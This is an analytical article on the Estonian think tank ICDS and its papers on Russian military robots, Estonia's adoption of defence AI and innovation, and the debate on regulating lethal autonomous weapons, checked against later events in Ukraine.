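# The International Centre for Defence and Security on military AI, autonomous weapons and NATO's emerging technologies

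## What ICDS is and what it has published on military technology

The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) is a think tank in Tallinn, Estonia, that works on defence, security and foreign policy. Since 2018 its researchers have written a handful of longer papers on military technology. They cover Russia's military robots, how a country of fewer than 1.4 million people can adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technology for its defence, and whether weapons that choose their own targets need a new treaty. Former or serving officials wrote or co-wrote at least four of the five main papers.

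ICDS is separate from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, which is also in Tallinn, and from the Baltic Defence College in Tartu, a staff college that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania run together. People do move between the three institutions.

### Origins, programmes and money

The idea for ICDS came from Jüri Luik, who got to know American think tanks such as Brookings and Carnegie as Estonia's ambassador to NATO in the late 1990s and then became defence minister. ICDS's *The Founding of the International Centre for Defence and Security* (2026), a short history based on interviews with the founders, describes what followed. A working group of four people from the defence ministry began a concept paper in 2005. In January 2006 three officials travelled to Washington to see how institutes there were funded, and found that private foundations and rich individuals covered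 much of the cost. Estonia had no private capital of that kind, so the founders settled on state money combined with academic freedom, an arrangement they knew from Sweden and several other European countries. Kadri Liik, the first director, hesitated to take the job until they convinced her that the centre would work independently.

They also decided that the centre should produce analysis that policymakers could use quickly, and leave multi-year studies to others. The technology papers fit that description. They make policy recommendations based mostly on documents, interviews and the authors' experience.

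ICDS is legally a foundation. It had 32 employees in the second quarter of 2026 and total assets of about €6.1 million at the end of 2025, according to Regia's register extract under the centre's Estonian name, *Sihtasutus Rahvusvaheline Kaitseuuringute Keskus*. Kristi Raik, a specialist in European foreign policy and previously the deputy director, has been its director since January 2025, according to ICDS's *Kristi Raik* page.

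Three programmes divide the research, and ICDS's *Research* page sets out who does what:

- **Defence**, under Tony Lawrence, studies military power: deterrence, the Baltic states' forces, the war in Ukraine, the defence industry and arms control. Its list of topics includes autonomous weapons and the effect on defence of emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), NATO's term for new technologies that it expects to change warfare, among them AI, autonomy, quantum technologies and biotechnology. The main supporter is the Estonian Ministry of Defence. Foreign embassies, allied governments and foundations also commission work.
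- **Foreign Policy**, under Steven Blockmans, covers relations between the great powers, the EU, Russia and China, including Chinese technology policy. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs is the main supporter.
- **Security & Resilience**, under Marek Kohv, deals with non-military threats such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. EDTs appear here a second time, as a problem for internal security and crisis preparedness, and the programme has worked on aerial drones. It has no single main supporter. Its clients include the Estonian parliament, several ministries, the State Prosecutor's Office and the electricity and gas grid operator Elering.

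The papers on robots, defence AI and autonomous weapons all concern armed forces, so their subject falls mainly under the Defence programme, which the defence ministry chiefly supports. ICDS names its supporters on that page but does not say how much each gives.

The ministry has also been involved in overseeing ICDS. When Sven Sakkov, a former deputy head of the defence ministry, became director, the chairman of the ICDS council was Jonatan Vseviov, then the ministry's permanent secretary, its highest civil service post, according to the public broadcaster's report, ERR News' *Sven Sakkov to take over as director of ICDS*. By the time Indrek Kannik, one of the four members of the original working group, succeeded Sakkov, Kristjan Prikk was both permanent secretary and council chairman, according to ERR News' *Indrek Kannik appointed new ICDS director*. The two later chairmen, Kusti Salm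 and Kaimo Kuusk, also came from the permanent secretary's office.

Salm signed the ICDS supervisory board's report on 2023, *Sihtasutuse Rahvusvaheline Kaitseuuringute Keskus nõukogu aruanne 2023. aasta kohta*. The board met five times that year, stressed the need for sustainable funding and backed the management's efforts to raise the share that comes from abroad. Under the State Assets Act, the centre must send its annual accounts to the finance ministry and the National Audit Office. It is therefore much closer to the state than the American institutes that Luik had admired.

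### Why technology matters to Estonia

Estonia borders Russia and cannot match it in soldiers, tanks or money, and new Russian weapons could widen that gap. Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021) start from this worry in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*. They describe Russia's campaigns in Ukraine and Syria as testbeds for robotic systems and examine the consequences for countries that border Russia and for NATO, which seeks to deter it. Estonia might narrow the gap with new weapons of its own if machines can do jobs for which its small army has too few people.

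Idarand (2023), in *Reining in Autonomous Weapons*, notes that many Estonian companies work on military robotics, ground and aerial drones, swarms, and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target. International rules on autonomous weapons would directly affect these companies, and a ban could make them lose foreign partners as well as products.

Estonia looks mainly to NATO when it decides what its forces need. It follows national and NATO requirements and largely disregards the EU's capability plan and annual defence review, according to a paper on Estonia's use of EU defence tools that the French institute IRIS (2026) published for the ARES Group, a European network of researchers on the arms industry. The paper also finds that Estonia argues strongly for EU money to build up Europe's defence capabilities. NATO's choices about technology therefore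 have an unusually strong influence in Tallinn.

### NATO's technology agenda

NATO first picked seven priority areas: AI, data, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and space. By 2024 the list had grown to nine. NATO had added new materials and manufacturing, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communications networks, and no longer listed data separately.

At the Brussels summit in 2021, the allies agreed to set up two institutions that might help turn a list of priorities into equipment for soldiers. The reasoning appears in an annual report that NATO (2021) published for its Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, twelve experts from companies and universities. They thought NATO lacked effective ways to work with academia and with small and medium-sized firms, where much of the new technology comes from.

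The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) deals with the early stage. The group planned for DIANA to give innovators grants, open existing test centres to them and put them in touch with investors whom NATO trusts. It would have regional offices on both sides of the Atlantic, and Tallinn later hosted a hub for the European side. The group wanted DIANA to tolerate risk and to work quite differently from the rest of NATO.

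The NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in companies that have outgrown grants. Twenty-one allies had joined it by the time of the report. The fund is wholly separate from DIANA and may invest in companies that never went through the accelerator, and DIANA's companies may raise money elsewhere. The group hoped for "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait years for a return, and advised NATO to judge the fund first by its strategic usefulness and only then by profit.

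A start-up with a navigation sensor that works without satellites, for example, could take a DIANA grant, try the sensor at a test centre and then sell a stake to the fund. It would still need a buyer for the product, because national governments equip armies, not DIANA or the fund. The advisory group therefore proposed counting how many of DIANA's innovators won contracts from defence agencies or other customers. For a small ally with a small procurement budget, buying the product may well be the hardest step.

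The plan's approach to private investors soon became outdated. The group expected investors with environmental and social criteria to find defence less and less attractive, and wanted to draw them in with "dual-use" technology. It meant that an innovation should serve NATO's tactical needs and also reduce global insecurity, which goes beyond the usual sense of having both civilian and military uses. A naval system might qualify if it also helped against human trafficking or illegal fishing. A few months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, European governments raised their defence budgets, and private investors then put more money into defence too.

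### The basic terms

Autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a given function without human input during that function, so a machine can be autonomous in some functions but not others. An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a land robot for transport, mine clearing, reconnaissance or combat, may find its own way across a field but still need a person to fire its gun. Another UGV may have no autonomy and be operated by remote control. Allik and colleagues found that Russian military thinkers similarly distinguish levels of autonomy for movement, awareness of the surroundings and attack.

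Dozens of countries have for decades fielded weapons with some autonomy, which recognise and destroy incoming missiles, aircraft or radars by a preset profile, usually with a human supervisor, as Idarand notes. The dispute is over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term used in UN talks for weapons that could select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition. The closest to a common reference is a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it.

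The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons which cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed LAWS there since 2017. It assesses them against international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before and during an attack. Many governments and campaigners want to add a standard of "meaningful human control", which would require people to keep real control over decisions to use force. What counts as meaningful is still disputed.

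### The main papers and their authors

ICDS itself published three of its five core works on military technology. The other two appeared with the ARES Group and with the Defense AI Observatory, a research project at the German armed forces' Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg.

| Date | Author | Publisher | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Mikk Raud, *Hedgehog Meets Dolphin* | ICDS | Can Estonia adopt Singapore's approach to defence innovation? |
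| February 2021 | Allik and colleagues | ICDS | How does Russia see and use military robots, and what does this mean for Estonia and NATO? |
| 2021 | Tomas Jermalavičius and Martin Hurt | ARES Group | How does Estonia innovate in defence, and what does this require of procurement? |
| February 2023 | Idarand | ICDS | How do the debate on LAWS and possible new rules affect military innovation, above all in Estonia? |
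| December 2023 | Tomas Jermalavičius | Defense AI Observatory | How is Estonia adopting AI for its defence? |

Jermalavičius worked on three of the five, including the robots paper, which he co-wrote while head of studies at ICDS. He had joined the centre in 2008 after posts at the Lithuanian defence ministry and the Baltic Defence College, where he had been dean. Sten Allik, the paper's first-named author, was a serving lieutenant colonel who worked on long-term capability development, with a focus on EDTs, at the headquarters of the Estonian Defence Forces. He had earlier led the forces' Centre for Applied Research. The other three authors came from outside the Estonian state: Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military and a non-resident fellow of ICDS; Konrad Muzyka, an independent analyst of the Russian and Belarusian forces; and Sean Fahey, an American graduate student who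 had been an intern at the centre.

Tõnis Idarand joined ICDS in September 2020 after a career at the Estonian foreign ministry that began in 1993. He had represented Estonia on the EU's Political and Security Committee, where member states' ambassadors deal with foreign and defence policy. Martin Hurt had been the defence ministry's undersecretary for planning and then, from 2005 to 2010, for investments, which made him Estonia's national armaments director. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS)* profile lists Hurt's posts, including one at Estonia's mission to NATO from 2016 to 2019.

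People with such careers know things that an outside scholar would struggle to learn. Hurt had run the procurement system that he and Jermalavičius wrote about. Allik worked on the capabilities for which the robots paper draws lessons. Idarand interviewed experts for his paper and thanks the Estonian National Defence Academy for its contribution. But these careers are also a reason for some caution. An officer who writes about what his own headquarters should do next is not a detached observer, and Idarand presents the position that his former ministry had defended at the GGE. A programme that depends mainly on one ministry also has an obvious reason not to embarrass it, even if nobody asks it to hold back. None of this shows that the authors distorted their findings, but it suggests that they are more reliable on how Estonian institutions work than on whether Estonian policy is right.

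Both the robots paper and Idarand's carry a disclaimer that the views in them "do not necessarily represent the official policy or position" of ICDS or any other organisation. Allik's argument therefore cannot be taken as the position of ICDS or the Estonian Defence Forces, nor Idarand's as that of ICDS or the foreign ministry.

The centre's anniversary history describes one case of open friction with the government. In 2012 an ICDS report on threats in the Baltic Sea region recommended that Estonia apply for observer status in the Arctic Council, the forum of the Arctic states. Two foreign ministry officials visited Riina Kaljurand, one of the centre's founders, on their minister's behalf and told her that this was Estonian foreign policy and theirs to decide. She recalls that the government later took up the theme itself. The episode is some evidence that ICDS could recommend a policy before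 the government adopted it and withstand official annoyance, though the account is the centre's own, and the ministry that complained was not the main funder of its defence research.

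## Russia's military robots and what they mean for Estonia and NATO

*The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* appeared in February 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Allik and colleagues thought it was a dangerous mistake to dismiss Russian robots, as some Western observers did, as a "Potemkin village" of machines that looked good at arms fairs but broke down in the field. Russian theorists expected robots to change how wars are fought, and the army tried them in its campaigns in Ukraine and Syria, where it tolerated failures and learned from them. Allik and colleagues therefore considered a robot's public failure poor evidence that the whole effort was failing, and thought Estonia and NATO should prepare for the effort to succeed.

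### How Russian theorists think about robots

Russian military writers call unmanned platforms "robotechnical complexes" (*robototekhnicheskie kompleksy*). The term does not specify a level of autonomy, and Russian planners had not decided how much autonomy they wanted in the long run. They expected autonomy to increase gradually and separately for each function, since each poses its own technical problems. Allik and colleagues found this approach more practical than the Western debate, which they thought focused too much on definitions.

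The theorists mostly saw robots as parts of network-centric warfare, in which sensors, commanders and weapons share data so that a unit that sees a target can quickly alert one that can hit it. They concluded that the United States had designed its version to fight technologically weaker opponents, while Russia would need one that worked against a stronger opponent. Russia was building two such networks, one for long-range precision weapons and one for tactical artillery, and drones found targets for both. In November 2019 the defence ministry announced a battle management system that combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources and gives a commander a ranked list of options within seconds. Russian tactical commanders already chose from a set of standard options, which made their decisions easier to automate than the staff work of a Western headquarters.

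Chatham House (2021), a London institute, similarly described Russia's priorities in military AI as disrupting the enemy's command and communications and gaining an information advantage.

Western armed forces usually justify robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, but the Russian authors cared more about combat effect. A machine feels no fear or fatigue, and a commander can sacrifice it. An unmanned spearhead could push into the enemy's defences, find the defenders and pin them down, so that the manned units behind it would not have to slow down. One Russian article claimed that a robotic infantry company would have seven times the firepower, use 20% fewer people and operate three times faster. Allik and colleagues sensibly took these numbers as a sign of enthusiasm, not as an estimate. They also noticed that the theorists offered no way to measure how large a part robots would play in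 a future war.

Most of the theorists expected a human to keep control of the "trigger", but it was unclear whether this meant approving each shot or approving a whole mission once and leaving the rest to the machine. Allik and colleagues suspected that Russia would give machines more autonomy in practice than its theorists proposed. It might let them decide whom to kill in city fighting, because buildings block radio signals, Russian commanders wanted speed, and Russian forces had shown little concern for civilians in recent wars.

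### Ukraine and Syria as test grounds

Russia denied that it was fighting in eastern Ukraine after 2014, so the only military robots it used there were aerial drones. Its artillery units learned to use them to find targets, aim precisely and check the damage. Some drones also jammed phone networks or sent false text messages to Ukrainian soldiers. By 2021 every manoeuvre and artillery brigade had a drone company. Russia's use of drones had improved greatly since the 2008 war in Georgia, when its Pchela drone flew so low that, in one description, "you could hit it with a slingshot", and sent back unintelligible pictures.

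Russia fought openly in Syria, where in 2015 it flew drones around the clock for the first time, according to Chatham House. It also tried ground robots there, including the mine-clearing Uran-6 in Palmyra and the armed Uran-9. *Red Robots Rising* (Bendett, 2017), one of the ICDS paper's sources, described the two wars as a rare chance for Russia to operate such machines in combat.

Allik and colleagues acknowledged the limits of these tests. Russia's opponents had weak air defences and could do little to interrupt the link between a drone and its operator, whereas NATO would try to disrupt it. Allik and colleagues expected this to push Russia towards drones that could work without an operator. They estimated that Russia was almost two decades behind the United States in armed drones, and noted in an annex that independent sources doubted state media reports that two models of combat robot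 had fought in Syria.

The claim that Russia learned from its failures is less well supported. According to the annex, the army adopted the Uran-9 in 2019 despite "serious deficiencies" in Syria the year before. The only upgrade the paper describes increased the vehicle's thermobaric rockets from six to twelve. This shows that Russia persisted with the vehicle, but not that it fixed the deficiencies.

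### What Estonia should do

An annex outlines how Russia might use robots against a neighbour, and the advice to Estonia follows from this scenario. Some of these uses were already possible in 2021, and the rest would need another five to ten years or longer.

In a crisis short of war, small drones flying low and slowly could disrupt airports and military bases. Estonia would struggle to detect them and could protect only a few key sites. Underwater vehicles could damage cables and pipelines from international waters, or appear near a port to frighten people and make the authorities look helpless. Commercial models would let Russia deny involvement.

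In open war, Estonia could no longer count on hiding its mobilisation or troop movements. Its usual plan was to trade ground for time, but its delaying operations would use up much of their strength on the unmanned spearhead and leave the manned Russian units behind it largely intact. Raids on Russian supply lines would lose their surprise, and jamming would ground Estonia's own drones unless they had considerable autonomy. The constant threat from above would wear down soldiers and civilians, an effect Allik and colleagues named "U-fear", with U for unmanned. The one new weakness they saw was that a robot force needs technicians and spare parts close to the front, where Estonian troops could attack them.

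Their recommendations to Estonia were:

- **Study Russia more closely.** Better knowledge of Russian robots and concepts should steer Estonia's own research and experiments, with the armed forces defining the problem and companies and universities working on solutions.
- **Share sensors between the military, police and border guard.** The network should track drones in the air and at sea and tell hostile ones from ordinary civilian traffic.
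- **Invest in counter-drone defences**, also shared, together with whatever electronic warfare the country can afford. The system must still let Estonia's own drones fly.
- **Deceive the enemy where hiding is impossible.** Troops should feed false signals to Russian sensors and keep command posts small and mobile. Fake minefields, laid quickly, could tie up mine-clearing robots.
- **Use cheap weapons in large numbers**, such as basic drones, or simple sensors combined with explosives.
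- **Recruit expertise from the reserve.** The regular forces cannot afford specialists in every kind of robot. The Estonian Defence League, a volunteer force, already had a cyber unit that could serve as a model.

These six items would demand a lot of a small country, and the paper doesn't give their costs or rank them by priority. A planner who could afford only two would need other sources to help choose them.

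### What NATO should do

NATO members were ahead of Russia in aerial drones, but none had deployed ground or naval robots with much operational effect. Allik and colleagues cited a 2018 NATO Parliamentary Assembly report that found only 4% of the alliance's collective scientific effort went to autonomy. They feared that NATO would pursue perfect technology while Russia fielded worse machines sooner.

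They therefore wanted allies to bring prototypes, including ground and naval ones, to exercises and wargames, and to shorten the time between trial and redesign. Allies should agree on what counts as "good enough". They should settle early how their machines will work together, because autonomous systems from different countries might otherwise endanger each other in the same battle. NATO should combine its work on AI and electronic warfare and simplify its command arrangements, which were too slow to match an automated Russian system. Closer and officially mandated cooperation with the EU would stop the two organisations from paying for the same research twice.

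Allik and colleagues' most contentious advice concerned ethics. They thought that political unease about "killer robots" was limiting research and even discussion within NATO, while Russia had no such inhibitions. They accepted that international law matters, but argued that it should not keep the alliance from understanding autonomy or an adversary's weapons. This is a reasonable case for research, but NATO would still have to decide which weapons to field.

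There is little evidence of what governments did with the paper. The Latvian defence ministry has a copy on its website, so the paper circulated outside Estonia, but that does not mean Latvia adopted its advice. At least one later academic article lists it in its references, alongside works on Russian defence innovation and the regulation of LAWS.

### Three machines from the annex

The annex describes dozens of Russian systems. The war in Ukraine since 2022 makes it possible to check three of them.

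Allik and colleagues considered the **Uran-9**, a ten-tonne UGV with a 30mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, "perhaps at the forefront" of Russia's work on land robots. Two months after they published, the defence ministry announced a first unit of strike robots with five Uran-9 systems, or 20 vehicles (Defense Mirror, *All-Robot Russian Military Unit to be Established Soon*, 2021). Breaking Defense (2021) suggested the same month that Russia's capability might be more rhetoric than reality. The sceptics were right about this vehicle, which has no documented combat record of any importance in Ukraine. Russia has attacked there with infantry, artillery, armour and aerial drones, without robot tanks leading the way. Allik and colleagues did warn that many of the robots on show would never become real capabilities, and that Russian planners did not expect to use land robots fully for another 10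 to 15 years, but they still based much of their picture of an invasion on these robots.

The **Orlan-10**, a small reconnaissance drone that can fly for up to 16 hours, was already one of Russia's most common models, and the annex describes its work with artillery and electronic warfare units. The full-scale war confirmed this role, as the Orlan-10 became a standard spotter for Russian artillery. Ukraine has shot down large numbers of them. The judgement about the Orlan-10 was the paper's safest, because Russia had been using drones this way against Ukrainian soldiers since 2014.

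The paper gives the **Lancet**, a loitering munition, only a few lines under "in development". Kalashnikov had shown it in 2019 and reportedly finished factory tests that summer. The entry for the larger version lists 12kg as both the drone's maximum take-off weight and the weight of its warhead, which cannot be right. The Lancet turned out to matter far more in Ukraine than the Uran-9. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes it as well established and widely deployed, with reported upgrades to its sensors and target recognition. The scenario in the ICDS annex correctly gave loitering munitions a role in hunting command posts and supplies, but the paper gave too much space to other machines and too little to the Lancet.

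By 2025 a cheaper drone, the Molniya, had overtaken the Lancet too. It is a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. According to Bondar, it first cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Allik and colleagues had recognised that large numbers of cheap drones could cause serious trouble, but they proposed this as a way for Estonia to resist Russia and did not expect Russia to adopt it on this scale.

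### Did Moscow deliver?

Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, asked this question for the American research organisation RAND. They agreed with the ICDS paper that Russia took robots seriously and used its wars to test them, but found that it still lagged behind the United States, Israel, China and others. They expected sanctions and the loss of skilled people to hold it back. To succeed, Russia would need private firms, universities, the arms industry and the military to work together, and they thought this cooperation would probably remain a weakness. They also dated Russia's first armed drone in service to late 2020, so the ICDS paper's statement that Russia had yet to develop one was already out of date when it appeared.

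Their doubts fit the established arms industry well. Kronshtadt, which makes the large armed drone Orion, had advertised AI assistance for operators and swarms under a single controller. Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded the swarms. The Orion behaves like an ordinary piloted drone, and Ukraine has repeatedly shot it down. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Russia instead filled part of its gap in long-range strike by buying Shahed attack drones from Iran and then building them at home, which the ICDS paper did not foresee.

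The networks that Marcinek and Han thought unlikely did appear, though mostly civilians and volunteers started them, not the state. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages, and the state paid for mass production after the drones proved effective at the front. A volunteer group called Project Archangel opened drone schools in about 20 Russian cities. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a combined combat unit and training centre modelled partly on such groups, and recruited some of their best crews into it. Rubicon's pilots targeted Ukrainian supply lines, antennas and satellite terminals, similar to the attacks Allik and colleagues had feared in Estonia's rear areas.

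Bondar's account also weakens their third step, that Russia was learning from its failures. At the start of the full-scale invasion, Russian forces lacked enough drones and structured training for their crews. Many commanders adapted slowly because they had formed their habits in earlier wars. An army that had drawn the right lessons from Syria should have been better prepared. Russia did learn quickly after 2022, but under the pressure of heavy losses and often from people outside the ministry. NATO exercises with prototypes are sensible, but they would reproduce little of that pressure.

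Sanctions hurt Russia less than RAND expected, at least for drone electronics. In drones that Ukraine had recovered, Bondar counted 705 parts suitable for AI, more than half of them from companies headquartered in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial components, which are hard to keep out of Russia. A drone containing such parts was not necessarily autonomous.

### How far Russia has gone with autonomy

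Most of the AI in Russian drones is used only to follow a target that an operator has already picked. If jamming cuts the signal to a Molniya, its onboard software follows the moving shape on the camera and completes the attack. A Lancet operator has described a similar aid for the last seconds of flight. ZALA Aero, the Kalashnikov-linked firm that makes the Lancet, says a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

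The V2U attack drone carries an Nvidia computer and software that uses a camera to search for and select targets. Those Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have controlled them after launch. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The V2U is a cheap aircraft, whereas Allik and colleagues had expected this step from ground robots in cities. They were right about the main reason for it, though, which is that jamming a radio link doesn't affect a drone that doesn't need one.

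In the most disturbing report, seven V2U drones left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the group chose its own targets. But the V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have directed the attack.

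## How a small ally can adopt AI and new technology

Russia could learn from its failures in Ukraine because it had enough soldiers and machines to absorb the losses. Estonia has two brigades, which it would fill largely with reservists in a war, so it can risk few failed experiments. ICDS researchers have therefore asked several times how such a small force can benefit from technology that it cannot develop on a large scale itself.

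Mikk Raud looked to Singapore for ideas in *Hedgehog Meets Dolphin* (ICDS, 2018), whose subtitle calls defence innovation the country's "secret weapon". Singapore is a natural model for Estonia because it is also a small state that relies on conscripts and reservists. But it has about four times as many people as Estonia, a far larger defence budget and state laboratories that work only on defence, so Estonia could adopt its methods more easily than it could match its scale.

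### Inventive companies, cautious army

In *Defence Innovation*, a paper for the ARES Group, Jermalavičius and Hurt (2021) concluded that Estonia cannot afford large, complex development programmes with uncertain results. In 2019 the country spent €569 million on defence, including about €78 million on equipment and only €3.1 million, roughly 0.5 per cent of the total, on research and development.

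Jermalavičius and Hurt interviewed 14 officials and experts, all anonymously, and found that much of the army did not want cutting-edge technology. Some officials feared that it would be too complicated for reservists, too easy for Russia to counter and too expensive to maintain. Jermalavičius and Hurt described the result as a "mid-tech" force, with advanced systems in a few areas such as command and cyber defence, and simple, robust equipment elsewhere. Such a force benefits more from an invention that makes something cheaper or easier to use than from one that pushes the limits of technology. This is a good answer to what a small reservist army should look for, but it doesn't explain how the army can find it.

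The Estonian defence ministry gave inventive companies €600,000 a year in grants of up to €200,000 each. Under its industrial policy, the main test was whether a product could sell abroad. A company could win a grant and develop a good product without the Estonian forces ever buying it. The ministry preferred to buy ready-made equipment in open competition. But foreign customers often want to see that the army in a company's home country uses its product, so Estonian firms needed their army as a "reference customer".

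Jermalavičius and Hurt saw a danger in this too, because the ministry and the companies might push the army into buying a machine for a problem it did not have. The army was poorly placed to resist, because it often struggled to define its own requirements. Research reached its planners irregularly, through personal contacts. Commanders were usually willing to let companies run trials with their units, but exercise time was short and was mostly spent certifying conscript units as ready.

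The paper has no formal list of recommendations, but it proposes that Estonia tie innovation to its ten-year defence development plan, which starts from operational needs. It also proposes more operational analysis, the study of how equipment would perform in combat. Several officials thought the lack of dedicated units for field experiments might become a problem. The headquarters was planning a programme to coordinate all work on autonomy, though its funding was uncertain.

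EU funds offered a way to share the financial risk. A consortium led by Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of UGVs, won €32.6 million to develop a common design for systems that combine manned and unmanned vehicles. EU money also helped to win over sceptical officers. Jermalavičius and Hurt doubted that the forces would have endorsed a project for an unmanned vessel without that money. They presented this as a success, but it also illustrates the danger they had described, since the navy thought the technology risky and mainly hoped to learn from the project.

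The mid-tech approach is limited by the need for interoperability, the ability to fight alongside allies' forces. Estonia's allies were moving quickly to adopt AI. A reservist can manage with a simple rifle, but a headquarters that cannot exchange data with an allied one makes it harder for both to operate. Estonian officials therefore wanted small countries to have access to large shared pools of data for training algorithms, and allies to settle the technical, legal and ethical questions together.

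### Who bought the Estonian robots?

Ground robots are the best test of whether a strong defence industry gives a country a well-equipped army. The ministry funded early research on military robots in the mid-2000s and later gave grants for work on unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). Milrem then developed the THeMIS, a tracked UGV that can carry supplies, casualties, sensors or weapons.

The Estonian forces tested the vehicle at home and in Mali. According to Jermalavičius and Hurt, these tests mostly examined whether it worked, and the army still did not seem to know how it would fit into its tactics. In 2020 Estonia and the Netherlands together ordered seven, as Army Technology reported. Four went to the Dutch army and three to the Estonian forces. Three are enough for trials but not to equip a battalion, though Estonia may have bought more since.

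Allied governments that wanted to help Ukraine did far more for Milrem's production than Estonia's own order did. Milrem had delivered 70 THeMIS to Ukraine and expected to reach 150 by the end of 2026, according to Shephard Media's *Milrem outlines plans for Havoc and Vector*. Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* (2025) reports that Germany paid for the first 15. The Netherlands pledged more than 100, and by June 2026 a Dutch plant had built the first of them, according to Sprenger's *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine* (2026). Army Technology's *Milrem to roll out more than 100 THeMIS UGVs for Ukraine* puts the company's capacity at up to 500 UGVs a year and lists ten foreign countries among its customers.

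Milrem is no longer Estonian-owned either. The German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann bought a minority stake in 2021, and by January 2024 the company belonged to Edge Group of the United Arab Emirates. Gosselin-Malo (2024), in *Estonian military robot maker weighs production in Ukraine*, pointed out that a factory in Ukraine could embarrass the new owners, because Abu Dhabi considers itself neutral in the war. Estonia still has the engineers and the factory in Tallinn, which would matter in a crisis, but it has less say over the company's decisions than readers might assume from the phrase "Estonian robotics".

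The army had some reason to wait, because nobody could be sure in 2020 which tasks would justify the cost, and the officers who waited may have saved money. Much of the tactical concept that the Estonian tests lacked has since come from the war in Ukraine. About 90% of the THeMIS vehicles sent there are the basic version for cargo and casualty evacuation, a much less ambitious role than Russia planned for its Uran-9.

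Other Estonian products did reach the army. Units were already using drones from Threod Systems by 2021, and conscripts and reservists in the Cyber Command had developed KOLT, a battle management system that gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. KOLT is perhaps the best model for a small force, because its future users helped build it and it met a need they already had.

### AI has to compete with ammunition

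Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made the choice harder by the time Jermalavičius (2023) wrote about defence AI in *Caught between today and tomorrow*. The Defense AI Observatory reprinted the study in *The Very Long Game* (2024), a book of 25 national case studies.

"Today" in the title refers to the threat from Russia, which forced Estonia to fill large gaps in its defences within a few years. "Tomorrow" refers to AI, which Estonia's allies were adopting and which it could not ignore if it wanted to fight beside them. Jermalavičius found that the urgent build-up, a shortage of resources and scepticism in the military about emerging technologies were together making AI a lower priority. But Ukraine's use of AI in the war also made Estonians curious about how a small state could offset a larger enemy's numbers.

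Jermalavičius identified several ways for Estonia's forces to adopt AI without a large programme. The military could add it to its own digital "kill webs", the networks it was developing to link sensors, commanders and weapons. Start-ups and other small companies were proposing uses. And the modern weapons that Estonia bought abroad already contained some AI. The book's introduction calls this last route, "learning by procuring", important in other countries too. It is cheap, but a buyer who doesn't understand the software depends on the supplier to explain what it does and when it will fail. Jermalavičius therefore recommended better military training and education, and better use of conscription and reserve training to build up knowledge of AI.

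Huismans, Lucas and colleagues (2026) twice repeat Jermalavičius's point about scepticism in *Small State, Digital Giant*, a study for RAND Europe. They write that "some analysts" consider the Estonian military inherently sceptical of emerging technologies, and they connect this with its weak internal structure for innovation. Both times the footnote cites only Jermalavičius. They also rely on him for the point that a small country has little room for error in a major change, and for the observation that air defence and ammunition had to come first.

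The RAND study is therefore a sign that other researchers take his work seriously, but it does not independently confirm the claim. Microsoft commissioned the study as part of a project on digital capability in NATO. RAND kept full editorial control and had the study peer-reviewed. Its researchers held interviews and workshops for the wider project, but they cite none of them for this claim.

The other evidence is limited. Jermalavičius and Hurt wrote of "conservative, cautious and sceptical" users in 2021, but this is the same researcher writing with a co-author. In *Estonia*, an academic chapter on AI and national security, Robinson, Hardy and Ertan separately call the country's approach "cautious curiosity" and warn against assuming that its success in e-government will carry over to AI. They are describing the public sector and industry as well as the military, so the chapter is better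 evidence of general caution than of specifically military caution.

Scepticism is also hard to distinguish from a sensible order of priorities. An officer who buys shells before software may think highly of AI but believe that an army without shells will lose. The claim of scepticism is plausible for 2021 to 2023, but nobody appears to have surveyed Estonian officers, and the attitude may have changed since.

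### The Defence AI Strategy and the letter with Finland

The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025) was the country's first. It appeared in March, days after the government announced that defence spending would rise from 3.3% to 5% of GDP, as Breaking Defense's *Estonia pledges major investments in military AI* (2025) reported. The ministry wants AI to speed up decisions, intelligence work and targeting, to make logistics and administration more efficient, and to strengthen the local defence industry. It wants its institutions to be able to adopt AI systematically by 2030, but admits that they have little AI expertise.

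On 30 June 2026 the Estonian Defence Forces signed a letter of intent with the Finnish defence ministry and NestAI, a European company that develops AI for defence. According to EDR Magazine's *Finland and Estonia launch cooperation on artificial intelligence research and development* (2026), the partners will start with AI that keeps learning after deployment, support for command decisions, and unmanned systems.

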